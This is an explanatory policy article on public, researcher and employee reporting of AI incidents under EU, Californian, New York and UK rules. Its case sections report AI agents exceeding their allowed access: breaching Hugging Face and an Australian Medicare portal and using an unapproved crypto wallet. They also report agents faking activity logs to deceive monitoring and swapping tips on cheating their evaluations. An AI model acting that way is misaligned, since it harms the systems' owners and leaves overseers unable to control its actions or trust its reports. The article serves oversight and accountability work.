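# Should researchers and the public be able to report AI incidents directly to authorities?

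## What counts as an AI incident and what counts as a report

AI incident reporting means recording events in which an artificial intelligence system played a part in harm, or nearly did, and sending that record to someone who can learn from it or act on it. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws requiring some AI companies to report serious cases to a public authority. Users, patients, employees and outside researchers also notice when something goes wrong, and the question is whether they should be able to report it to the authority directly.

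Whether people should be able to report AI incidents directly to authorities involves three questions: who may file a report, whether the authority must read it, and whether the authority must then act or at least reply. A law can settle one of these and leave the others open. A regulator that publishes an email address lets anyone file a report but doesn't promise to read it. A regulator could also read every report, add it to its statistics, and never reply. People often misunderstand each other because they have different questions in mind. An official who says the public can already report may only mean that a web form exists, while a person whose mother was harmed wants to know what will happen next. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, also separates who submits and receives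 reports from what happens after a report arrives.

### Incidents, near misses and flaws

In the simplest sense, an AI incident is an event that implicates an AI system in harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. A flaw is a condition or behaviour of the system that could lead to harm. Incidents and near misses happen at a particular time and place, whereas a flaw persists until someone fixes it, and one flaw can cause thousands of incidents or none.

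Official and semi-official definitions build on these ideas but set different limits. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that sets many of the shared terms in AI policy, restricts incidents to cases where harm has actually occurred. It defines an incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. The definition includes psychological harm and deliberate misuse. It can also cover harm that occurs before a system is released, as when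 a developer infringes copyright by training on someone else's material. An event that only "could plausibly lead to" such harm is an AI hazard, a category that includes near misses.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection that a nonprofit has built up since 2018, includes near misses. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. Because the event need only be alleged, the editors require a source that supports the account but not proof that it is true. "Near harm" is narrower than the everyday near miss, because something outside the system must have prevented the outcome. For example, it is near harm if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not if the robot's built-in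 safeguard detects the abnormal movement and shuts it down. The database classifies a danger that has not yet produced a qualifying event separately, as an "issue".

Researchers who probe AI systems tend to focus on flaws. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents an open-source form for reporting flaws, defines a flaw as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The definition does not require intent or harm.

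Suppose a man who takes a blood thinner asks a chatbot whether he can add ibuprofen for a sore knee. The chatbot answers that the combination is safe, although it raises the risk of serious bleeding. He remembers his doctor's warning and ignores the answer. The table applies the OECD's and the AI Incident Database's definitions to this case and three variations to show how much the definitions differ.

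| What follows the chatbot's answer | OECD terms | AI Incident Database terms |
|---|---|---|
| The man ignores it | Hazard | Usually an issue or a product error |
| He is about to take the pills and a pharmacist stops him | Hazard (near miss) | Incident (near harm) |
| The chatbot corrects itself before he acts | Hazard, arguably | Usually not near harm, so no incident |
| He takes the pills and suffers a bleed | Incident | Incident |

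The chatbot's output and the flaw behind it are the same in every row, and only what happens afterward differs. Longpre and colleagues' definition of an incident also includes real-world events that result in policy violations, so even the ignored answer might qualify if the developer's rules forbid dangerous medical advice.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares a larger set of definitions and finds the same split. Most definitions written for policy, including the OECD's, require actual harm, while several others include possible harm. One repository, AIAAIC, counts events that potentially cause harm, but only once they become public, so it would not count the case of the man with the sore knee if he told nobody. The legal categories are narrower still, and neither the EU AI Act's "serious incident" nor the "critical safety incident"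 in California's SB 53 would cover advice that a user ignored.

The definition has practical consequences for someone outside the company. The man knows about one conversation, but he cannot know whether the chatbot gave the same answer to five hundred other people, or whether one of them ended up in hospital. If an authority accepted only incidents from the public, he would in effect have to prove something he has no way of finding out. The AI Incident Database deals with this by inviting people to submit a case whenever they are in doubt and leaving the classification to its editors.

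### Five things that go by the name of reporting

The word "report" covers at least five different acts, and the man with the sore knee can attempt four of them.

Individuals cannot file mandatory reports. The law requires these from companies that develop or use AI systems and names the authority that receives them, which under SB 53 is the California Office of Emergency Services. A company may have to report the same event more than once. In the European Commission's draft template, as Sidhu and colleagues describe it, the first report needs only a provisional account of what went wrong, and the company gives the root cause in a final one.

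A voluntary report is one the sender has no duty to make. It goes to a public authority or to a body that collects reports on the authority's behalf. In American aviation, NASA runs such a scheme for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, and treats the reports as confidential. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recipients pool voluntary reports, look for patterns, warn users, and draw on the reports for good practice or future rules. They can do all of this without investigating the sender's own case, and none of it entitles the sender to a reply.

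A complaint, unlike an incident report, alleges that somebody has broken a rule. It goes to the body that enforces the rule, which can investigate and use whatever corrective powers the law provides. The EU AI Act includes a right to complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products already on sale. A right to complain does not replace a channel for reporting incidents, because an incident may not involve a broken rule. The chatbot's advice about ibuprofen could be dangerous and still break no rule, which would leave the man with no grounds for a complaint. A company's failure to complete compulsory paperwork, however, may give grounds for a complaint even if no one was at risk.

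He can also report the flaw to the company behind the chatbot. This is the quickest route to a repair, because normally only the developer can change the system, but the developer is also the recipient most free to do nothing. Longpre and colleagues surveyed twelve reporting channels at AI companies, security coordinators and incident databases. The company channels accept reports only about the company's own systems, and sometimes only about part of the problem. Google's AI vulnerability programme, for example, accepts three of the four categories of prompt attack that Google defines. Eight of the twelve channels do some coordination with other organisations, but recipients do not pass reports on by default, so a researcher whose finding affects three developers' models has to notify each of them. Only three of the twelve channels allow anonymous reports.

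Last, he can submit the case to a public database. At the AI Incident Database, editors can publish the case, classify it and link it to similar ones. They cannot compel a company to hand over records or order it to change anything, and they do not rule on who is right. A submission also needs a source, such as a news article, a court filing or, failing those, a first-hand post on social media. The database calls each source document a "report", and several reports may describe one incident. The 6,173 reports that McGregor (2026) announced at a workshop in May 2026, in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, are therefore not a count of separate incidents or of messages from victims.

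An employee of the company could also use several of these routes. Whistleblower law would then affect whether the employer may punish her for it.

### Companies must, the public may

Other industries have long divided reporting roughly between businesses and the public. Bommasani and colleagues, in a June 2025 report requested by California's governor, write that mandatory reporting typically applies to businesses, while users and the public may report voluntarily. Governments run reporting systems for vaccine side effects, vehicle defects and cyberattacks on American infrastructure. The web portal of the US cybersecurity agency CISA takes both mandatory and voluntary reports.

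Bommasani and colleagues recommend the same combination for AI, with mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, because they expect the two together to yield the most evidence. Developers hold information that nobody else has, but citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to identify harm from a technology. A legal duty also does not guarantee reports, and some evidence suggests that compliance is low even where reporting vaccine reactions is mandatory. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes citizen reporting as a strand separate from mandatory and voluntary reporting, as well as an agency that would investigate incidents and issue safety recommendations.

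However, "may report" only settles who can file. Bommasani and colleagues observe that these systems work well when agencies have the staff and resources to review what comes in, so whether a report is read depends on the agency's budget, and the person who filed it can't insist on a review. They also advise starting with a tightly defined set of harms, because overly inclusive criteria elsewhere have buried useful reports among useless ones. The advice is sensible for a new agency, but it conflicts with the aim of making reporting widely accessible. If the initial list leaves out near misses, the man with the sore knee would be allowed to file a report, but his incident would not qualify.

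### The OECD's common reporting framework

Reports are hard to combine if each country's form has different questions, no matter who files them. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out a shared format for the OECD. They began with 88 possible criteria from four existing sources, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's portal for product recalls, and cut them to 29. Ten of these appear in at least three of the four sources, and the other nineteen fill gaps.

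Seven of the 29 are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system relates to the event, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. For several of these the reporter picks from fixed options, which makes the answers comparable across countries and sectors. The options for severity, for instance, are hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster, so a user can report the ignored advice about ibuprofen even though it isn't an incident in the OECD's sense. The optional fields include the date, the country, the name and version of the system, and the organisation that built or deployed it. A user who doesn't know which model runs behind a shop's chatbot can therefore still complete the form, though such gaps make it harder to count incidents by developer later.

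Perset and colleagues want governments to be able to learn from harm that has already surfaced elsewhere. They argue for agreeing on a reporting format now because aligning national systems later would be costly.

The OECD's framework "should allow anyone to report incidents", provided that the reports meet certain quality standards. Submitters can describe themselves as a user, an affected stakeholder, an employee of the developer, a member of a public interest group, or a person with none of these roles who knows something about the event. Anonymity fits less easily, since the mandatory field about the submitter has places for an email address and an affiliation. The framework can serve both mandatory and voluntary schemes. It complements national rules without replacing them and leaves each country free to decide how it responds, so it does not require any authority to accept reports from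 the public.

In 2026, the framework's uptake is easier to see in research and tools than in the work of regulators. The OECD's register of AI policies lists it as active and non-binding, under the entry *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents*. The OECD planned to test the framework on its own AI Incidents Monitor, which gathers cases from the news, by opening the monitor to submissions. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the submission process as still in development, and its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) bases its analysis on press coverage.

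The European Commission has also drafted templates. Sidhu and colleagues compared them with the OECD's and found that the Commission's focus on identifying the exact product, by its number in an EU database, its serial or batch number and its software version, while the OECD's give more space to the setting in which people used the system. Most members of the public could not supply a batch number as easily as a manufacturer can.

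The OECD took part in developing FLARE-AI, the form that Longpre and colleagues built so that one submission can reach several developers, coordinators and databases at once. In the United States, the basic format was still unsettled in May. McGregor ended his talk at that month's National Institute of Standards and Technology workshop with a list of next steps that included common data fields, standards for managing incidents, and "naming things".

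## Who may report under EU, US state and UK rules

California expressly lets members of the public report AI incidents to the state, though the state is not required to review their reports. The EU takes incident reports from companies and complaints from anyone. New York's law focuses on reporting by developers, and the UK has no dedicated channel for reporting AI incidents.

### The European Union

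*Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it occurred. The provider is the body that develops the system and puts it on the market. High-risk systems are those subject to special rules under the Act, such as software that screens job applicants or works as part of a medical device. A serious incident is one that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

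The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did. The Act also sets final deadlines, counted from when the provider learns of the incident.

| Event | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious incident in general | 15 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law that harms people in several countries | 2 days |

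After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. It may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause without first telling the authority. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the provider's report. It must also notify the European Commission of every serious incident, whether or not it has taken action.

A hospital or employer that uses a high-risk system is a deployer. Article 26 requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to tell the provider first and then the authority. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, it takes over the provider's duty to report. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone who uses AI in a personal, non-professional activity, so the man who asked a chatbot about ibuprofen is not a deployer. A patient whose hospital uses a faulty diagnostic system is not one either,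 although she may be the first to know something went wrong.

Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, came into force and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 73 is in a different chapter from the main requirements for those systems, so a lawyer could argue that its date did not change. This would probably make little practical difference, because the duty falls on providers of high-risk systems and would cover almost nothing until the rules defining those systems take effect.

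The guidance on Article 73 is also late. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission did not publish a draft until 26 September, with comments open until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The Commission's page still offers the guidance and the template only as drafts.

Article 55 already places a separate duty on the companies behind the most capable general-purpose models, the kind that power the leading chatbots. They must report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. The article sets no deadline in days, but a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets limits of between two and fifteen days. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident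 de sécurité* points out that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before the duty applies. If the man with the sore knee took the pills and ended up in hospital, the developer of the chatbot's model might have to report this to the AI Office, but the man could not file that report himself.

Article 85 of the EU AI Act allows any person or organisation with grounds to think that somebody has infringed the Act to complain to the relevant market surveillance authority. The complainant need not have suffered any harm. The authority must take the complaint into account in its surveillance work and handle it under its own procedures, which EU product law requires it to have. But Article 85 does not oblige the authority to open an investigation or entitle the complainant to a decision. It also sets no deadline, even for a complaint from the family of someone who died,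 whereas a provider's report of the same death would give the authority seven days to take measures.

The postponement has also left people with fewer grounds for a complaint, because fewer rules are in force. They can complain about practices that the Act already bans, such as AI that manipulates people in harmful ways, but someone harmed by a badly tested recruitment system may have to wait until the testing requirements apply.

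### California

California's law covers far fewer events than the EU's but lets more people report them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result
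- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test meant to draw out that behaviour

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. Bad medical advice to one person fits none of the four kinds, even if the person dies.

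Developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million that fails to report risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million, which only the Attorney General can seek.

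The same statute requires Cal OES to set up a reporting mechanism for frontier developers and for "a member of the public". The portal is online, and Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* invites both groups to report confidentially. A report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short and plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a frontier model. A victim can usually give the date and the description, but explaining why the event qualifies takes some knowledge of the statute, and hardly anyone outside a company knows how it uses its models internally.

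Cal OES "shall review" reports from developers but "may review" reports from the public. Both phrases appear in the same sentence of the law, so the difference seems deliberate. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee described the mechanism as a way to ensure that officials track severe events and address them promptly, but for public reports the statute leaves that to the agency's discretion. Even for developers' reports, state AI laws do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence a company must keep, according to *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026).

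Incident reports to Cal OES are exempt from California's public records law, whoever sends them, so a journalist cannot use that law to find out whether twenty people reported the same model. Cal OES or the Attorney General may pass reports on to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies after strongly considering risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security.

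From January 2027, Cal OES must also send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information. The statute limits this report to incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, so a public report that staff never review need not be counted. LAist describes the annual report more broadly, as covering incidents that the agency receives from the public and from large developers.

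California may soon change parts of this system. In November 2026 it published recommendations that include expanded safety incident reporting, emergency powers to shut down models, and mandatory outside oversight. None of the proposals listed in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) mentions reports from the public or would change "may review" to "shall review". Ziosi (2026) notes in *Trust but Verify* that California can still choose how to triage incident information. Cal OES could therefore decide to read every public report without a new law.

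### New York, Illinois and Washington

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed in 2025 would have required developers to report certain events that merely showed an increased risk of critical harm, including a model acting autonomously in ways no user had asked for. This would have covered some near misses. The final version, from 2026, adopts a definition close to California's but gives developers 72 hours to report, rather than California's 15 days. Reports go to DIGIT, a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

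The duty to report falls on developers, and there is little sign that anyone else can file. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) describe the Act's reporting processes as obligations of developers and call for independent incident reporting. They would have less reason to call for it if New York already ran a public portal. They also point out that a company has trouble observing what goes wrong once it releases a model's weights for anyone to download. The company required to report an incident may then learn of it after others do.

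Illinois has passed a law similar to SB 53. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, but by October 2026 companies had begun to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework laid out by President Trump, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. A self-regulatory framework does not give the public a right to report.

### The United Kingdom

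In June 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank that works on extreme risks, called for a national reporting system in Tommy Shaffer Shane's report *AI incident reporting*. Shane pointed out that Britain leaves AI to existing regulators, each in its own sector, so incidents that belong to no sector can go unrecorded, and the government department responsible for AI policy has no full picture of them. He argued that central reporting would show ministers where regulation was failing, help them respond quickly to major incidents, and give early warning of larger harms.

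CLTR suggested that the government start modestly by recording incidents in its own use of AI in public services, asking regulators where the gaps were, and piloting a central database. These first steps did not include a public right to report.

The government does not appear to have built such a system since, and Britain still has no general AI law. A cybersecurity bill that ministers introduced in November 2025 would widen the duty to report cyber incidents, but only for operators of essential services, data centres and IT suppliers. Members of the public can report only through the schemes for particular sectors. Patients, for example, can use the medicines regulator's Yellow Card scheme to report faulty medical devices, including AI software that counts as one. A general chatbot is not normally a medical device, so in Britain the man with the sore knee could report his bleed as a side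 effect of ibuprofen and mention the chatbot as background.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. On July 16 it announced an attack of more than 17,000 automated actions, which it believed an AI agent had carried out. OpenAI disclosed days later that the agents were its own, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face therefore found and published the incident before OpenAI had connected it to the internal test.

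California did not treat OpenAI's breach as reportable. At a legislative hearing on August 10, a lawmaker asked Jonathan Snow of Cal OES whether the portal had received any reports (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). Snow gave no number but said OpenAI's case "did not meet the threshold". He also acknowledged that the state had learned of the breach, and of similar ones at Anthropic and Meta, because the companies chose to disclose them. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

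The state's position is easy to follow for three of the four kinds of critical safety incident, because nobody died or was injured and nobody has suggested damage near a billion dollars. The fourth kind, deception, is less clear-cut because it requires no injury. KQED reports that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the statute excludes only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking ability. Mission Local reported that an investigation by the AI research nonprofit METR, published after Snow testified, found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That looks like deception aimed at monitoring. Whether it also showed "materially increased catastrophic risk" is a matter of judgement, and SB 53 gives outsiders no way to contest the state's answer.

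Even without the report, California's Attorney General opened an investigation, served OpenAI with a subpoena and sued the company on November 16. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that his office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices.

OpenAI filed a serious incident report with the EU. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) doubts that the AI Act required one. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers the incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. The disagreement matters because companies act on their own reading of the duty to report. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report when a separate incident, known as RubyGems, came to light, although the AI Office knew of the case and was in contact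 with the company.

In October the Commission disclosed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated as the first test of the rules. The office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews story. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents.

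If Hugging Face had used California's public portal on July 16, it could have given the date and a detailed description, but not whether the attack involved internal use of a frontier model, because it did not yet know whose model was responsible. Cal OES would not have had to read the report and, on the view it took in August, would have found that the event did not qualify. In the EU, Hugging Face could not have filed under Article 73, and it could have complained under Article 85 only if it had grounds to think that somebody had infringed the Act.

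Such a report might still have helped the state. Cal OES would have had an account of the attack several days before OpenAI explained it, and could have asked the frontier developers in California whether any of their tests had gone wrong. But only people inside OpenAI could have given the earliest warning. Snow told the hearing that the company had detected similar behaviour from its agents in the weeks before the breach.

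## The case for reports from employees, researchers and affected people

The argument for letting people report AI incidents directly to an authority has four premises:

1. Companies do not see every incident that their systems cause.
2. They have reasons not to report some of the incidents they do see.
3. Other people see some of the incidents that companies miss or keep to themselves.
4. An authority can do things with a report that a company inbox or a public database cannot.

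Companies that miss or withhold incidents leave gaps in what an authority knows. Employees, researchers and affected people can fill those gaps only if they notice those incidents and the authority uses their reports.

### Companies do not see every incident

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared Microsoft's records of hundreds of thousands of incidents in its generative AI services from June 2020 to February 2024 with records of an equal number from its other cloud services. People, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of the others. About 6.6% of people's reports of generative AI incidents were false alarms, compared with 11% of the monitors' reports.

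The figure is weaker evidence about harm to the public than it seems, because "people" includes Microsoft's own engineers as well as its customers. Most of the incidents were failures such as slow responses or botched deployments, and bad output accounted for only 14.5% of the serious cases the team examined in depth. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so monitoring may have improved since. The database also leaves out incidents that nobody noticed. The study is good evidence that one company's monitors missed many AI failures a few years ago, but we can't use it to estimate how many harms companies miss today.

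Sidhu and colleagues cite the same figure. They also argue, independently of it, that some harms are so spread out that neither the developer nor the deployer can detect them, so the only source of information is reports from the people affected. A monitor might flag the chatbot's advice about ibuprofen, but the developer's logs wouldn't show the bleed, because it happens at home or in a hospital.

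Better monitoring by developers will find events that no outsider could, but it can be slow and covers only what happens inside the company's systems, which limits how much of the gap it can close. Developers already screen conversations as they happen and search old logs for what the first screening missed. OpenAI has extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all of its reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In October, OpenAI disclosed four incidents from June, three of which it had not known about until August or September.

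### Companies have reasons not to report

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved non-public data but no personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from emails and text messages that the government later released.

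| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |
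| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and also objected to how it had notified the government, as ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports. (He dated the breach to 18 July, but the released documents put it a month earlier.)

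OpenAI appears to have missed the breach for the first eight weeks of the delay, then found it in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. The next four weeks are harder to excuse, because its security team already had the incident on file. The documents don't establish a motive, and checking a finding takes time, but a company can also have reasons to wait, since a report can lead to bad press, an investigation or a lawsuit. OpenAI chose to disclose its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which California did not treat as reportable, and the state later sued the company over it.

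Another case from 2026 offers more direct evidence of reluctance. OpenAI's agents spent about two months using DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki, to swap tips on cheating in their evaluations. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) says unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. The European Commission said it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but did not say when, so the company may have told a regulator while keeping the incident from the public.

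The best evidence against the need for outside reports is what OpenAI has published without any US law requiring it. By mid-October its disclosure page described 19 cases, some of them embarrassing. In one, an agent got around access controls to download 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* says the company's new disclosure framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems. In some respects the framework is broader than the legal duties. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the wiki incident, for example, fits none of the EU code's categories cleanly.

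So the public can learn things from voluntary disclosure that it would not learn from mandatory reporting. But OpenAI set up the page after the Hugging Face attack and published the framework less than two weeks after researchers exposed the wiki, which suggests that outside pressure strongly influenced both decisions. OpenAI also decides what goes on the page and can stop publishing at any time. Its openness is not typical either. A Stanford group that tracks transparency found that only three of the 13 companies it studied regularly report incidents, according to CalMatters.

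### Other people do see them

The wiki's moderators were deleting the agents' pages in June, about three months before the story broke. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, later counted more than 15,000 edits by agents and noticed that about half the accounts had names referring to OpenAI. Volunteers then looked for more and traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

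Those volunteers could read what the agents had posted, but mostly couldn't tell who was running them, and many of their finds lack independent confirmation. Outside reports often have this weakness, because the person can describe the effect but has to guess at the cause. That matters less if an authority can ask the companies likely to be responsible to check their logs.

The Medicare breach does little to support this premise. Australia's security agencies failed to detect it, and there is no sign that any researcher or patient did either, so a public reporting form would have made no difference. Between 12 August and 10 September, only people at OpenAI who knew of the breach could have told Australia.

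### Employees

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They objected to broad confidentiality agreements and asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put nearly $2 million of OpenAI equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, though OpenAI later backed down. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, and that the dangers that worried the signatories were not yet illegal.

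California's SB 53 deals with part of that problem. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* sets out who gains from it.

| Person | What they can report with protection from retaliation |
|---|---|
| Any employee | A violation of law, including a developer's failure to report a critical safety incident |
| An employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents | The same, plus a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law |
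| A contractor | Nothing, unless a court accepts that they are in effect an employee |
| An outside evaluator | Nothing |

If no law has been broken, the protection in the second row covers only reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not cover reports to Cal OES, so an engineer who used the state's incident portal to warn of a lawful but catastrophic danger might have no protection under SB 53. Even if she chose the right recipient, the danger would have to meet SB 53's high threshold for a catastrophic risk. The state can fine an employer that retaliates at most $10,000, although the employee can also sue for damages.

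Early drafts of the bill covered all employees, contractors, board members and officers. Legislators narrowed it in September 2025, shortly before it passed. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly, and that developers worried about their trade secrets. The worry about secrets is reasonable, but it mainly supports making reporting channels confidential. A contractor who tests a model for dangerous abilities may know as much as an employee does. Federal whistleblower laws for aviation, railways and motor vehicles cover contractors, and California's health care law also protects patients.

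A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect current and former employees who report violations of law or a failure to respond to substantial dangers (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). An employee who suffered retaliation could get her job back with double back pay. The bill was still in committee in June 2026 (Legisletter, *S. 1792*). By December, Congress also had three broader proposals for frontier AI, all of which would create a regulator within the Commerce Department (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Such a regulator would at least give federal whistleblowers an obvious place to report.

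The EU protects more people. Its 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers contractors, suppliers' staff and relatives of the person reporting, and since August 2026 it has applied to violations of the AI Act. National authorities must acknowledge a report within seven days and normally give feedback within three months, which is more than the AI Act guarantees an ordinary complainant. The AI Office has also run an online tool for whistleblowers since November 2025. But under the AI Act, the directive protects people who report violations, so someone who reports strange behaviour that breaks no rule may be in the same position as the people who signed the 2024 letter.

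Retaliation is also hard to prove, even where the law forbids it. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said her dismissal was unrelated to her objection, and outsiders have little way to check.

### Independent researchers

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and colleagues, argues that AI companies should treat outside testers much as software companies learned to treat outside security researchers. External researchers bring skills and perspectives that a company's own team lacks, and many flaws carry over from one developer's model to another's. The paper proposes a standard form for flaw reports and rules of conduct for researchers, company disclosure programmes that accept a wide range of flaws and offer a legal safe harbor, and shared infrastructure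 to pass reports to everyone affected.

Researchers need a safe harbor because finding a flaw often means doing something the company forbids. Terms of service commonly ban attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, so a tester can lose her account or face a claim for breach of contract. In the United States she may also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers, and about copyright law's ban on circumventing technical protections. Since 2022 the Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Act. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and testing a chatbot for bad medical advice may not count as security research.

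Some material, most obviously sexual images of children, is illegal to possess or send for any purpose. Longpre and colleagues surveyed twelve reporting channels for their later work on FLARE-AI, and only one, the AI Incident Database, offers guidance on handling such material.

Several developers now promise not to pursue security researchers who follow their disclosure rules, but the scope is usually narrow. Of the four company channels in the FLARE-AI survey, three accept only security vulnerabilities. The rules also direct reports to the company. In its disclosure policy, OpenAI asks for an encrypted report of any security incident and requires the sender to share the information "unconditionally". A researcher who took the same finding to an authority would have no clear assurance that the company's promise still protected her.

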